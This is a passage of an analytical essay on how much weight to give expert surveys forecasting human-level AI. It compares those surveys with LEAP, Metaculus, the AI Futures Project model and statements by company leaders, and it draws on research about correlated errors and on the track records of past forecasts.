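Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when most of the predictions are poor. Predictions that are too early offset those that are too late. If each of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question typically erred by 30 years, and their errors were independent, the average would typically be off by 30/√1714 years, which is less than one year.

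Shared errors do not cancel. If everyone also errs by ten years in the same direction, the average will still be ten years out, no matter how many people answer. More generally, if the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then n respondents are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, 1,714 researchers are worth about four. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar point in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), arguing that extra believers add no weight to an opinion if they would have adopted it whether or not it was true.

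AI researchers could easily make the same errors because they read the same papers, attend the same conferences and see the same products released. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The two answer formats provide direct evidence of shared error. The pooled 50% dates for HLMI from the two groups are 17 years apart, so whatever the best estimate was, at least one group's date was wrong by eight and a half years or more.

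Different kinds of forecasters can share errors too. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

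There is still a mathematical case for averaging. The squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individual answers minus their variance. The average therefore always does at least as well on this measure as the individuals do overall, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. If HLMI arrived in 2040, the mean of the five invented dates would be wrong by 38 years, while the individual answers would have a root-mean-square error of 74 years. However, three of the five people would have been within ten years. The mean does better on squared error because squaring gives so much weight to the answer of 2200. This advantage does not guarantee that the average is close enough to the truth to be useful.

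### Whether disagreement shows a lack of expertise

Grace and colleagues treat the spread of answers as a sign that their respondents are not accurate forecasters, because answers that differ so much cannot all be close to the truth. A sceptic could go further and argue that knowing how to train a model may give researchers no special ability to predict when machines will match people. Astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse because they have a reliable method for calculating it, but AI researchers whose 50% dates range from 2030 to 2073 evidently have no such method. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, also asks why there is no robust expert consensus on the subject and what that means for everyone else.

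The sceptic is probably right that no researcher can calculate the date, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions of a late date as much as early ones. If a minister dismisses the survey because the experts disagree, and then plans as though HLMI cannot arrive before 2060, she is relying on a more confident forecast than theirs.

Researchers who disagree widely about dates can still agree on weaker claims. About 85% of those who gave probabilities for HLMI put the chance within 10 years at 50% or less, and about 85% put the chance within 40 years at 10% or more. Most of them therefore thought HLMI was neither almost certain by 2033 nor almost impossible by 2063. This agreement does not extend to FAOL, since at least half of the respondents to that question gave a chance of 10% or less even within 50 years.

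### Disagreement as a reason for a wide range

In an example by the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has a particular reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers when they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it.

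Toby Ord, also a philosopher, applies similar reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026. Well-informed people have disagreed about the date for years, and anyone who makes a narrow forecast gives almost no chance that those who disagree see the matter more clearly. Ord therefore thinks that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His own median is 2038 for AI that could double the rate of scientific progress and, if its goals were wrong, take over the world. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

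Ord adds that individual experts also give wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is a prominent advocate of early dates. In the forecast Ord cites, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. He gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Anyone who planned only for arrival in 2030 would be preparing for something Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen.

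Taking the pooled HLMI curve seriously this way means giving weight to both the 20% chance that HLMI arrives by 2031, which is soon enough to affect decisions made now, and the 20% chance that it arrives after 2110. Forethought also warns against using uncertainty as permission to pick a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not assume it will stay quiet just because that is more likely.

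One objection is that survey respondents are often not peers. Few had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, and someone who has studied the question for years has less reason to defer to a colleague's quick answer than to an equally careful one. Thomas Kelly, another philosopher of disagreement, argues more generally that the evidence still counts after people learn that they disagree, so a person who judged it well need not move halfway towards someone who judged it badly. His argument is hard to apply, because people who judged the evidence badly usually believe that they judged it well.

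Another objection is that averaging can make a forecast too cautious when people have different evidence. Suppose two doctors each think a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and each then runs an independent test that raises their estimate to 80%. Someone who knows both results should put the probability at about 94%, but the average of the doctors' estimates is still 80%. This objection is weaker for AI researchers because they rely largely on the same public evidence. That shared evidence makes their errors less likely to cancel, but it also makes the pooled curve less likely to be too wide as a result of averaging forecasts based on different evidence.

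### Looking for a better-informed group

The obvious signs of expertise do not much help a planner who wants to rely only on the best-informed respondents. Grace and colleagues found that neither a researcher's citation count nor their time in the field had a significant effect on when they expected HLMI. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia did expect it 11 years earlier than everyone else, but this gives no clear reason to trust either group more.

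People who have thought more about a subject should know more about it, but their opinions may also have drawn them to it. Grace and colleagues raise this problem for questions about AI's effects on society. Respondents who had thought a lot about those effects gave a median chance of 9% that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. Thinking about the risk may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more. Specialists in forecasting AI could be self-selected in the same way.

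The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is one such group of specialists. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define its arrival as roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI itself. Most people who answered the 2023 survey had no comparable evidence, so the specialists are better informed on this point.

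But the same specialists describe the acceleration as "very unexpected". Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Their new forecast shows how quickly a well-informed group can change its mind, so there is reason to keep some probability on other dates even when adopting the group's forecast.

To avoid simply choosing the experts whose date they like, planners need a test that does not depend on the date, such as how accurate the experts' past forecasts were. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had forecast most accurately over the previous 18 months, and were usually only a little too optimistic. But they also have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress. And because AI advanced quickly throughout that period, anyone who consistently expected fast progress would have been right on many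 questions at once. Even a long list of correct forecasts from those months therefore amounts to only a few independent tests.

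## Whether AI researchers are good at forecasting AI

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting". Similarly, a medical researcher can know more than anyone about a disease without knowing when it will be cured. There is now evidence on how much the distinction matters, because psychologists have studied which experts forecast well in other fields, and some of the respondents' predictions have come due since 2016.

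### When expert judgment can be trusted

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions under pressure, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that similar signs tend to precede similar outcomes, and the expert must have learned those regularities through long practice with prompt feedback. A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to give way has seen many burning buildings and usually learned within minutes whether each judgment was right. Someone who picks individual shares may have as much practice and feel just as confident, but share prices contain few regularities that a person can learn.

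Kahneman and Klein add that a professional can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another, which seems true of AI researchers. A researcher who predicts that a change to a model will reduce its errors can often test the prediction within days, and makes hundreds of such predictions over a career. HLMI will arrive at most once, and until it does, nobody can score a forecast of its date. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, too short to see the outcome of even a ten-year forecast.

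Language models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computing power, and some forecasters use such trends to estimate dates. But a trend gives a date for HLMI only if the forecaster also knows what level of performance amounts to doing every human task, and nobody has observed that level. Few respondents had thought much about the date, so most of their answers were probably intuitive guesses rather than extrapolations from trends.

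Philip Tetlock studied forecasting in politics and economics, where feedback is slow and often ambiguous. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 people who commented or advised on these subjects for a living to give probabilities for future events, and scored tens of thousands of their forecasts over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Specialists barely beat well-informed people forecasting outside their own field, although both groups did better than students who had read a short briefing. Tetlock and Dan Gardner later wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events five years away, a much shorter period than the 24 years that respondents to the 2023 survey forecast for HLMI.

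Expertise can help with longer-range forecasts on some subjects. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, possibly because a nuclear programme takes years of preparation that specialists can recognise. There are no earlier cases of HLMI to learn from, and researchers disagree about what would have to come before it. On these general grounds, AI researchers should be fairly good at judging what AI will do in the next year or two, and poor at naming a year decades away.

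### An old comparison of experts and laypeople

A stronger claim is that AI experts predict AI no better than laypeople. People who make it often cite *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They attributed 62 to experts and 33 to non-experts, and found no clear difference between the two groups. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction.

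Katja Grace reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the comparison apparently rested on a misread spreadsheet. The published data did not record who was an expert. One column marked predictions that relied on "expert authority", which seemed to mean that they appealed to an expert's opinion, either the predictor's own or someone else's, without further argument. That column marked 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had counted as coming from experts. A researcher who argued from a model would therefore have been counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion would have been counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

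The finding that experts and laypeople gave similar dates does not hold after this correction. Even without the error, it would have shown only that the two groups gave similar dates, not that they were equally accurate, because most of those dates had yet to come. The correction does not affect the clustering at 15 to 25 years, which depends only on when each person made a forecast and which year they named. It also does not affect individual failures, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that people who forecast AI lack the conditions under which experts do well, above all feedback, and that argument does not depend on the spreadsheet.

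AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of surveys that the project updated until 2024, includes a better comparison, Toby Walsh's 2017 survey of 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 non-experts. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts, 22 years sooner than among AI experts. Researchers' opinions can therefore differ from the public's, but nobody can yet say whose dates are more accurate.

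Only the oldest survey on the list has a median date that has already passed. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when a computing system would show intelligence at adult human level. Fewer than a third expected it by 1992, almost a third chose 2022, and the rest expected it later, so the median was 2022. AI Impacts points out that this 50-year wait is longer than the median in recent surveys, contrary to the common belief that early predictions were wildly optimistic. Those who said 1992 were wrong, and 2022 was also too early for a machine as capable as HLMI. But if HLMI arrived in 2030, the median 50-year forecast would have been only eight years off.

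### The milestones since 2016

The milestones in the AI Impacts surveys provide more forecasts to check. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared the dates that respondents had given in 2016 for 32 milestones with what AI had achieved. He judged the predictions about right overall, counting six that were too early and six that were too late. Only one result fell outside the respondents' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

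The dates in his tables suggest that respondents judged the overall pace of progress better than which tasks would come first. Eleven of the milestones had a 50% date in 2023 or earlier. By June 2023, AI had reached between nine and eleven milestones (his tables are inconsistent about two). Only five of these were among the eleven that respondents had expected by then, and the other four to six were among the 21 they had expected later.

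The 2022 respondents did much worse on the same questions. Alexander found that AI reached nine milestones earlier than they had predicted and none on time or late, and that eight of the nine fell outside their 90% range. AI had reached some of them before the survey began. The program Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but the respondents did not expect AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. AI reached five others with the release of ChatGPT, a few months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

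This test came so soon after the survey that it could hardly have shown anything except what looks like a strong bias towards late dates. The earliest 50% date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so by June 2023 no milestone could have missed its date, and any that AI had reached would count as early. It is more worrying that respondents gave future dates to things AI had already done. Either many of them did not know, or they assumed the question must mean something harder.

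The 2022 respondents were little better at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order. Even at 0.2, the predicted order would account for only 4% of the variation in the actual order. With 32 milestones, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time.

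Alexander suggests that people often give a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of estimating a date. He cites Platt's Law, the joke that forecasts of human-level AI always place it about 30 years away. Someone who says "six years" whenever a task seems hard but possible would have named 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI did the task in 2023, the first answer would look impressive and the second foolish, although the same habit produced both. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between repeating the same date and repeating the same number of years. Grace and colleagues similarly found that later respondents gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey and earlier dates for three. The good results from 2016 may therefore be partly due to luck.

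Alexander also graded the predictions by what AI had done, although the respondents had predicted when tasks would become feasible. Beating people at Angry Birds may have become feasible years ago without any leading laboratory trying it. Grading by achievement makes such predictions look too optimistic, and can hide that others were too cautious.

### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

The respondents' largest known error concerns mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The pooled date in the 2023 survey was 2050, so the expected wait grew from 27 years to about 30, the figure in Platt's Law, although the two results may use slightly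 different statistics.

AI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI expressed the whole result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof while working with Anthropic's model Claude, and that he and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes the same day.

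The primary source for the correctness of the Riemann proof is the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the proof's 17 million lines without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as specialists had already stated it in Mathlib, and several separately written programs then checked the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a further check on computers at the University of Waterloo, which covered all 175,187 files and found no errors.

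The prediction did not fail merely because a talented mathematician was involved. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, which a strict grader might object to, but also notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Under AI Impacts' definition of feasibility, the milestone may even have arrived before September 2026. If OpenAI needed less than a year for Navier–Stokes, the task was already feasible when its work began.

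Other forecasters also expected a longer wait, though the 2024 survey's date was later than theirs. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 for the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), although it required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI will solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

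Respondents whose 50% date was 2054 may still have given 2026 some chance. If the chance of arrival within t years follows the simple curve 1 − 2^(−t/30), which reaches 50% after 30 years, the chance of arrival within 21 months is about 4%. Events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 cases. The respondents dated dozens of milestones, so one surprise of this size would not by itself prove that their judgment was poor.

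### A general bias or uneven progress

If researchers generally underestimate how fast AI improves, their date for HLMI is probably too late. But their forecast may have missed because AI advanced unusually fast in mathematics, in which case the miss is much weaker evidence about their forecasts for surgery or house wiring.

Respondents had also given late dates for proving theorems fit for a top journal, with a 50% date of 2066 in the 2016 survey, 2037 in 2022 and 2045 in 2023. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can also prove publishable theorems, so one development made all these mathematical predictions fail. One likely cause is that a computer can easily check a formal proof, so developers can let a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward the correct answers without a person grading each one. Much computer code can be checked this way too, but attempts at wiring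 a house are much harder to check in such numbers.

Forecasts of other kinds of progress partly support this explanation. Todd found that AI did far better than most forecasters predicted on difficult tests of mathematics and programming. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Progress on physical work has been slower than some survey respondents expected. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that AI would fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, but according to Alexander it still could not in June 2023.

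People also notice early successes more than missed dates. Newspapers report it when AI solves a famous problem decades ahead of a forecast, but rarely when a robot fails to fold shirts by the expected year. A fair test would grade every milestone in a survey on a day fixed in advance. The 2016 predictions are now suitable for such a test, because 28 of the 32 have 50% dates no later than 2026. A new grading could find dates that were too early as well as too late on nearly the whole list, which was impossible for the 2022 predictions when Alexander graded them.

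The mathematics and programming results together are good evidence that researchers' dates were too late for work that a computer can check. AI Impacts had argued that researchers' dates were probably too early, because people tend to enter fields that they expect to succeed and to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Any such optimism was too weak to keep the mathematics dates from being much too late. There is much less evidence that researchers' dates for physical work were too late, so shortening every wait in the survey by the same proportion would not be justified.

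### From milestones to an arrival date

Even a perfect record on milestones would leave open whether respondents can date HLMI. Someone who predicts next year's abilities can look at prototypes and recent test scores, while someone who predicts HLMI has to judge problems that no one has yet solved. HLMI also requires every task, so it cannot come before the slowest one:

T(HLMI) ≥ max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ),

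where each T is the year in which machines become able to do one task. The tasks that AI has already mastered are by definition not the slowest. A record built from them therefore contains no direct test of the forecasts that matter most for the final date.

This also limits how much an early success should move the date. Suppose HLMI required only solving a famous mathematical problem, which the 2023 respondents expected in 2050, and wiring a new house, which they expected in 2040. HLMI would then be expected in 2050. If AI solved the mathematical problem in 2026, 24 years early, the HLMI forecast would move only ten years, to 2040, because the wiring would still be needed. If HLMI also required surgery, and that was not expected until 2055, the early solution would not move the forecast at all.

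Some direct evidence suggests that skill at short-range forecasting does not settle when HLMI will arrive. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, who did slightly better but not by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI adds that large gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, may or may not lead to wider effects on society. People can therefore agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI.

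Misses in one direction can still be a reason to move the long-range date, because an error about the general speed of AI research would affect every task. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that researchers' waits are twice too long for everything, and a 70% chance that they have no general bias. The chance of AI solving the mathematical problem within 21 months was about 4% if there was no bias, and about 8% if the true median wait was 15 years instead of 30. Because the early solution was twice as likely under the bias, her confidence that the bias exists should rise from 30% to about 46%. Halving the 24-year wait for HLMI would move the date from 2047 to 2035, so she should give the earlier year more weight than before.

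An early solution in mathematics should change her mind less if she thinks AI often makes sudden leaps in particular subjects, because it would then be unsurprising even without a general bias in the forecasts. Several early results in unrelated kinds of work would be much stronger evidence of such a bias than several in mathematics. If AI could also do surgery and house wiring decades before the survey's dates, uneven progress would no longer be a good explanation.

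Alexander warns against correcting a forecast in only one direction. He saw people who expected AI late consider only that forecasters might have fallen for hype, while people who expected it early considered only that forecasters might be clinging to the status quo. Survey respondents may already have tried to allow for these biases, so a reader who adjusts their dates on a hunch could make them less accurate. The warning applies less to corrections based on a record of scored forecasts. Given the record so far, it is reasonable to move the dates moderately earlier and widen the range on both sides, since researchers who missed by 28 years in one direction could also miss badly in the other.

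### What the researchers' knowledge is worth

AI researchers know things that other people don't, such as which methods have failed and what an experiment costs, and they often see new abilities before the public does. Grace and colleagues argue that this familiarity puts them "in a good position to make educated guesses". Tetlock's results are compatible with this, since his experts beat the briefed students, though they gained little from being specialists.

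This kind of knowledge is most useful when a question asks about it directly, but even then the answers can vary greatly. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. AI Impacts reports that about half said 5 to 10%, which implies a total of 200 to 400 years at a constant pace. A similar question in the 2023 survey led to a median projection of 19 years. Faster progress between the two surveys may explain some of the difference, and Hanson's sample was tiny. Still, asking researchers about progress they have already seen does not by itself produce a dependable date.

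Alexander would keep even weak forecasts, partly because, like Forethought, he worries that people use uncertainty as permission to pick a convenient date. He adds that anyone who thinks human-level AI is more likely to arrive in 20 years than in 20 seconds is already forecasting. AI Impacts argues that a government deciding whether to regulate a technology has to guess at its future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. It also advises treating the survey's figures as rough estimates, and says that commissioning further analysis is often better than acting on the exact numbers.

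A planner can therefore give the survey date a small weight instead of ignoring it. Suppose the planner has two independent estimates of when HLMI will arrive, the survey's 2047 with a typical error of 30 years and another of 2035 with a typical error of 10 years. If neither is biased, the standard method weights each by one over the square of its typical error. The survey then gets a tenth of the weight, and the combined date is about 2036. If the other estimate were as unreliable as the survey, the two would get equal weight and the combined date would be 2041.

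## How the surveys compare with other forecasts

A planner who gives the survey date only a small weight needs other forecasts to combine it with. These can come from a standing panel of experts, forecasting websites, specialists with a mathematical model, or the heads of AI companies. Most are newer than the October 2023 answers that produced the 2047 date, and outsiders have begun to check how accurate some of the forecasters are. But hardly any of the forecasts are about HLMI, so a reader has to compare the events being forecast before comparing the dates.

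### The eighth wave of LEAP

The newest date from a large group of experts is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the eighth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 76 of LEAP's 339 experts are computer scientists and another 76 work in the AI industry. The rest are 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

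The institute sends the same people new questions every month and plans to continue until 2028. Most questions are about quantities that anyone can check within a few years, such as the share of US electricity that AI will use in 2030 (the median expert forecast 7%). This lets the institute find out which panelists forecast well and reward accuracy. AI Impacts cannot yet judge the accuracy of an answer such as 2047.

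In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in many ways. LEAP defines it as a commercially available AI system that can do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It would not have to do physical work, such as wiring a house or operating on a patient.

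Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and, assuming it happens, gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

Both median years are therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century. To get the overall probability for a year t, a reader has to multiply:

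P(AGI by t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by t, given AGI before 2100).

For the experts, this gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's heading for the result, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", leaves out the condition, which makes the experts' date look about seven years earlier than it is.

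A footnote in the same post defines the event as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. This standard is higher than the 90th percentile and has no limit on cost. The two-part definition that accompanies the result is the right one to quote with the 2050 date.

The eighth wave also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Because these averages compare the same people, a change in the sample cannot explain the rise, although it might explain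 changes between the AI Impacts surveys. Individual forecasts varied more than the averages, with 15% of people raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

### Metaculus and other open sites

Metaculus pools forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Users can revise their forecasts at any time, and the site scores them when a question closes, so the main reward is a reputation for accuracy. This system works well for elections and other near-term events but gives little feedback on AGI.

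Metaculus has more than one AGI question. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes a "weak" version, in which a single system must do several things that a typical college graduate finds easy, such as solving the mathematics part of a university entrance test from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In early 2020 the community expected such a system to be announced in 2050. The date later moved to October 2042, and then, within about a year, to January 2026.

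A more demanding Metaculus question has four conditions, one of which requires general robotic abilities. In December 2024, its forecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would meet all four by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. In 2020, their median had been about 50 years away. The 2024 forecast is now two years old, and the site's forecasts have moved by more than a decade in a single year, so 2031 is not a reliable current estimate.

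On Manifold, where people bet play money, the user RemNi posted a looser question about AI that could perform "any intellectual task that a human being can". *Forecasting AGI* suggests that the different criteria may explain why the probabilities on Manifold and Metaculus differed. If so, forecasters on the two sites might have had similar expectations about AI progress.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to find out how quickly their performance declines as questions become less ordinary, such as how one event would change the chance of another. An AI system's date for HLMI would have the same weakness as a superforecaster's, because a good record on elections and prices is only indirect evidence of skill at dating an event with no precedent.

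### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a small group of named specialists. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland has ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They built a mathematical model of AI progress, and each enters his own estimates for the quantities nobody can measure. Since April 2026 they have aimed to update their forecasts every quarter.

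In their November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. By this they mean AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

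Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration of progress at Anthropic, perhaps 80% of it due to AI. They conclude that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times faster (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Extending the trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. When the group ran its full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

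Several of these methods rely on recent evidence from the same company, so their agreement is less convincing than it looks. METR also would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 times, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times (1.3^0.8), and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

The model still depends on judgment. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. One reason for the change was new data. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's model Opus 4.6, had lowered the length of task such an AI must be able to complete from three years of human work to one.

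In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Frequent updates let readers see such mistakes quickly, but a quoted date may be outdated within a few months.

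The group wants AI companies to pause or slow development, and an early date makes that request more urgent. But its members publish precise forecasts under their own names, so an uneventful 2027 would damage their reputations. Other close observers accept part of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

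### What company leaders predict

Leaders of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI that is "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during the US presidential term ending in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AI with all human cognitive abilities in perhaps five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035.

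These statements usually lack a precise definition and a probability. FutureSearch, a company that tracks dated forecasts of when AI will automate most cognitive work, says most famous people in AI make no specific predictions and generally do not update the ones they make. Company leaders see unreleased models, so they may know things other forecasters don't, but they are also speaking to investors and customers.

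### When the same year means different things

One of these groups did use the surveys' own definition of HLMI. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict that year's developments and to say when they expected HLMI. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent among those who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043, and the pooled date for a 50% chance was 2047.

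The definition cannot explain the gap of 13 to 17 years between the two groups. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, and three-quarters of its forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also answered more than a year after the other group, when AI had progressed further. Who answers a survey and when they answer it can evidently shift the forecast date about as much as changing the question format.

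| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | When given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI: machines do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people, if science continues undisturbed | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey | FAOL: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 |
| AI Digest forecasters, in Epoch AI | HLMI | Median 2030 | About the start of 2025 |
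| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | A majority of LEAP agrees that a commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters, in Forecasting Research Institute | Same as for LEAP experts | 50% by 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus | AGI with four conditions, including robotic abilities | 50% by 2031 | December 2024 |
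| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 |
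| Sam Altman | AGI, undefined | Probably by January 2029 | January 2025 |
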